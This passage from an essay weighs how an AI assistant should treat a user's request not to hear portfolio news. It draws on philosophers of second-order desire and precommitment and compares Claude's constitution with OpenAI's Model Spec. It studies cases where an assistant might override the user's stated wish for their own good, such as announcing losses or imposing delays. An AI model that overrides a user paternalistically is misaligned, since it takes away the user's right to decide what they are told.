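Frankfurt defended something close to the first three steps as part of a theory of free will and of what makes someone a person. The theory doesn't cover what other people should do, so the fourth step needs a separate defence. For example, agreeing that the addict really wants to quit doesn't give a friend the right to lock him in.

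The fifth step is often false. "I don't want to know" expresses a desire about news, while Frankfurt's theory concerns desires about desires. A user fighting the urge to check their balance has a desire about a desire. A user who finds market reports tedious just wants fewer of them and has no urge to resist. Both have a meta-preference in the broad sense, because both care how the assistant treats them, but Frankfurt's argument applies only to the first.

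Richard Jeffrey's *Preference among Preferences* (1974) fits such conflicts into decision theory. In Jeffrey's theory, people rank propositions, and "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is itself a proposition they can rank. A smoker can therefore prefer to smoke and also prefer to be someone who would rather abstain. Let L stand for looking at the portfolio and N for not looking, and read A > B as "the user prefers A to B". The user can then consistently have both of these preferences:

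L > N

(N > L) > (L > N)

So if the user checks the balance on Monday, that doesn't prove they didn't mean the remark. But Jeffrey's notation doesn't show which of the two preferences the assistant should follow. Wishing you had a preference also differs from asking someone to act as if you had it. A smoker who wishes they didn't want cigarettes may still be furious with a friend who hides them.

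Frankfurt himself allowed that people may form second-order desires capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson objected that second-order desires are just more desires, so their order can't explain why they should have authority. If a desire needs backing from a desire about it, that second desire seems to need backing too, and so on without end. Watson instead based authority on what the person judges to be worth wanting.

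Watson's objection seems right, so the portfolio remark's authority depends on how much thought went into it. The user typed thirteen words in the middle of a budget. If they later spend an evening thinking about their retirement and ask for the balance, they will have put more thought into that request, even though it is only about a number.

### Commitments meant to bind

Some people want others to hold them to an earlier decision even if they later ask to reverse it. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and he orders them in advance to ignore any plea for release and tie him tighter.

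Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), defines binding oneself as making one decision to raise the chance of carrying out another later. Elster requires the person to set up something in the outside world, so a private resolution doesn't count. Thomas Schelling (1984), in *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice*, describes a drug clinic in Denver where patients could leave a letter confessing their addiction, which a doctor might address to his licensing board. The clinic mailed the letter if a random test found cocaine. In psychiatry, a "Ulysses contract" is a document in which a patient, while well, asks doctors to treat them during a future episode even if the patient refuses at the time.

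A user who wanted an assistant to refuse a later request would probably mention that request, as in "Don't tell me before January, even if I ask." They might explain why they expect to ask for bad reasons, perhaps because they sold everything in the last crash. They might also go to some effort, such as deleting the broker's app or giving their spouse the password, and say what would end the arrangement. The portfolio remark includes none of this. Its firm tone isn't enough to show that the user wants a later request refused, since people speak just as firmly when they are merely annoyed.

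Even when a person has made a real commitment, someone else must decide whether to follow it or a later request that contradicts it. Schelling discusses a woman who asks her doctor in advance to withhold anaesthetic during childbirth, even if she demands it. During labour, the pain may be distorting her judgment, or she may have learned something from it that she couldn't have known beforehand.

An assistant could avoid choosing between the two by offering a waiting period. In the earlier model of temptation, the user gave in because the discomfort of resisting was immediate and the calm came later. If the assistant takes a day to deliver the figure, both lie in the future, so the user keeps to the plan and has no reason to ask. Now suppose the user has really changed their mind, and not knowing would bring only 3 units of calm instead of 6. With the discomfort still at 4 units and both counted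 at half, resisting is worth:

−½ × 4 + ½ × 3 = −0.5

This user asks anyway and gets the figure a day later. The wait therefore separates a passing urge from a change of mind, and nobody loses access to their own money. The model doesn't account for how unpleasant waiting is, and a wait achieves little if the user can immediately check the broker's app. It also suits only users who have asked for it, because imposing a delay on someone who made a passing remark would treat the remark as a commitment they never made.

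### When the user asks or looks

The user made the remark for their own benefit, so they can cancel it. If they ask "How is my portfolio doing?", the assistant should answer. It needn't ask whether they are sure, because it has no evidence that they had committed to not asking. But asking once isn't a request for daily updates, so the assistant can then go back to not volunteering such news.

The question about the house cancels less of the user's earlier remark. The user may not have noticed that the answer depends on their portfolio, and they have given the assistant a reason to use the figure without clearly asking to hear it. The assistant can therefore still consider the remark when deciding how much to reveal, for instance by offering a yes or no about one house. The remark doesn't justify a misleading answer, because a user who declines to hear a fact hasn't agreed to be deceived about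 it.

Evening visits to the broker's app are weaker evidence than a request, because they may be the habit the user was trying to break. The assistant also has little reason to start giving updates, since a user who opens the app already sees the figure and unrequested updates could reinforce the habit. It can wait until the next date it had set for asking whether the remark still holds.

### Overriding the remark for the user's good

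Paternalism is interfering with someone's choices for their own good and against their wishes. Doctors who hid a diagnosis to spare a patient were acting paternalistically. An assistant that tells a user news they have refused to hear may also be acting paternalistically, though it discloses information instead of hiding it.

The case for overriding the remark is that someone who has declined all news can't judge whether a particular piece of it is worth hearing. If a thief is emptying the account, hearing about it may ruin the user's evening, but not hearing could cost them their savings. Telling them can also serve their freedom to choose, because they can still act today, such as by phoning the broker.

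John Stuart Mill, usually a critic of paternalism, gives an example in *On Liberty* (1859) that supports intervening. A man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks a passer-by may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill thinks the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. This compromise is harder for an assistant, because the user may have already refused the warning.

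One argument against overriding a user's refusal is that the assistant can't see their full situation. The user may be recovering from a breakdown brought on by money worries, or may have arranged for a sister to watch the account. Users who find that the assistant overrides their refusals may also stop linking their accounts. And an exception for "important" losses would apply mostly in crashes, when the user most wanted to be spared the news.

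The case against overriding the user's remark is much stronger for market losses than for theft. The remark was about how the portfolio was doing, and most investors can't do anything useful about a crash. Few of the reasons for refusing market news are also reasons for letting a thief continue.

### Is an emergency outside the scope?

On a middle view, the assistant never has to override the user. The user was talking about the market and hadn't considered theft, so the remark doesn't cover it. When the assistant reports the theft, it does what the user would have asked for, much as Mill's passer-by does what the man on the bridge wants.

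This may sound like a polite term for overriding the user. One way to check is to compare the two approaches in cases where what the user meant conflicts with their interests.

| News | Middle view | Override for the user's good |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fall in value | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| A theft the user never considered | Tell | Tell |
| A form that would recover $15 in fees | Tell, since the remark isn't about forms | Perhaps not worth mentioning |
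| A crash the user could limit by selling, after they said "however bad it gets" | Stay silent | Tell |
| A theft, after the user said "not even if someone is robbing me" | Stay silent | Tell |

The approaches disagree in the last two rows and may disagree about the form, so the middle view differs in more than name. It requires the assistant to stay silent about some things that will harm the user, which overriding the remark for the user's good would not allow.

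Every event has some detail the user didn't picture, so a determined interpreter could place any bad news outside the remark. The assistant should instead ask whether the user's likely reason for refusing news applies to the event. It should also use that reason to extend the remark, because an assistant that considers the user's purpose only to justify speaking is overriding them. If the user wanted to be spared distress, their reason covers a newspaper article about the collapse of their largest fund, even though the article isn't a report on their portfolio.

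Under the earlier rule, if wrongly withholding a fraud alert is nine times as bad as wrongly giving it, an assistant that is 80% sure the user wants silence should still speak. Calling the theft "outside the scope" of the user's remark would misdescribe the assistant's reasoning, because it believes the user probably did mean to include theft. The assistant is acting on the user's priorities if the ratio reflects how much this user would mind each mistake, but it is being paternalistic if the ratio reflects how much a sensible person ought to mind, because it has then substituted its own priorities.

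The hardest case is one where the warning itself reveals the unwanted news. Suppose the user bought shares with money borrowed from a broker. After a fall, the broker makes a margin call, which means it will sell some of the shares unless the user pays $8,000 by Thursday. An investor who knows what a margin call is will realise that prices have dropped. If the user made the remark to keep from selling in a panic, their own reason supports telling them, because silence would lead to a sale they wanted to avoid. If they made it to avoid distress, telling them partly overrides their request, and the assistant would do better to admit this: "I know you didn't want to hear about the portfolio, but the broker needs a decision from you by Thursday."

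### What the developers' rules imply

Claude's constitution (Askell and Carlsmith, Anthropic, January 2026) asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, while a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content. Claude should also consider the user's deeper goals, unstated standards, right to make decisions about their own life, and long-term wellbeing. The constitution gives no formula for weighing these. It warns Claude against paternalism and against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

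In one of their examples, which resembles the case of the form due on Friday, Claude notices a second bug while fixing the one it was asked about. Claude should point out the second bug but not necessarily fix it. By the same reasoning, it would mention the form without filling it in.

They also suggest imagining two newspaper reporters, one writing about harm done by AI assistants and the other about preachy or paternalistic ones. The first would be interested in an assistant that watched a theft and said nothing, and the second in one that kept announcing small losses to a user who had asked it not to. Either reporter could write about the margin call, so the test doesn't settle that case.

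OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on an order of priority. Later messages can supersede earlier instructions, but the model presumes that earlier context still matters when that is plausible. OpenAI also tells the model to consider how much time has passed between messages, so a remark made in March would count for less in October than it did ten minutes after the user made it. The model may push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect their final decision.

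OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that contextual hints can change defaults such as tone or style, but changing others, such as truthfulness, takes an explicit instruction. A passing "keep it short" can therefore shorten later answers, while the portfolio remark doesn't permit a misleading answer about the house.

OpenAI has since revised these rules, with smaller updates in December 2025 and August 2026, listed in its *Model Release Notes*, and a larger revision on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the reasons for the larger revision: models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision adds a part called "consider context carefully",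 which covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people want. This matters for the portfolio remark because a saved note isn't a message in the current conversation, so the rule about later messages doesn't obviously apply to it.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec and reports that the order of priority is essentially unchanged. Mowshowitz summarises the guidance on context as using what the model knows about a user without overgeneralizing from it or overriding the details of a request. The model should also work this knowledge into its answers silently or naturally where possible. That is sensible for a preference about tone, but when the model silently acts on "I don't want to know", the user will find it hard to notice that something was left out.

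In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to consider how a person might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to reflect, and to raise these where appropriate, such as when someone is about to send an angry email they might regret. But the model shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. So if an assistant predicts that the user who keeps opening the broker's app will soon want updates, it should ask, or wait for them to say so.

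Neither company's rules were written around this example, but they probably imply the following.

| Conflict | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| The house question | Answer honestly, and ask how much detail the user wants if that is unclear | The later question takes priority where the two conflict, but the remark can still limit the detail |
| Evening visits to the app | Consider the user's long-term wellbeing without assuming what they "really" want | Don't treat a predicted change of mind as a decision |
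| The theft | Tell, since the user's deeper goals and wellbeing both favour it | Tell, since the purpose of the remark probably doesn't extend to theft |
| The theft, after an explicit refusal to hear of one | Unclear, since autonomy and wellbeing conflict | Raise the risk when the user refuses, then respect the decision |

The two approaches differ most in the last row. OpenAI's rules make the outcome easier to predict, while the constitution leaves Claude more room to respond to a user whose refusal seems to come from a crisis. Difficult cases remain difficult under both. Mowshowitz complains that several rules already support the answers in many of OpenAI's new examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when the rules conflict.

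Published rules also describe what developers intend, and models don't always follow them. When OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These models are no longer the newest, and the scores average over everything from safety limits to tone, so a model could score well and still mishandle a user's refusal to hear bad news.
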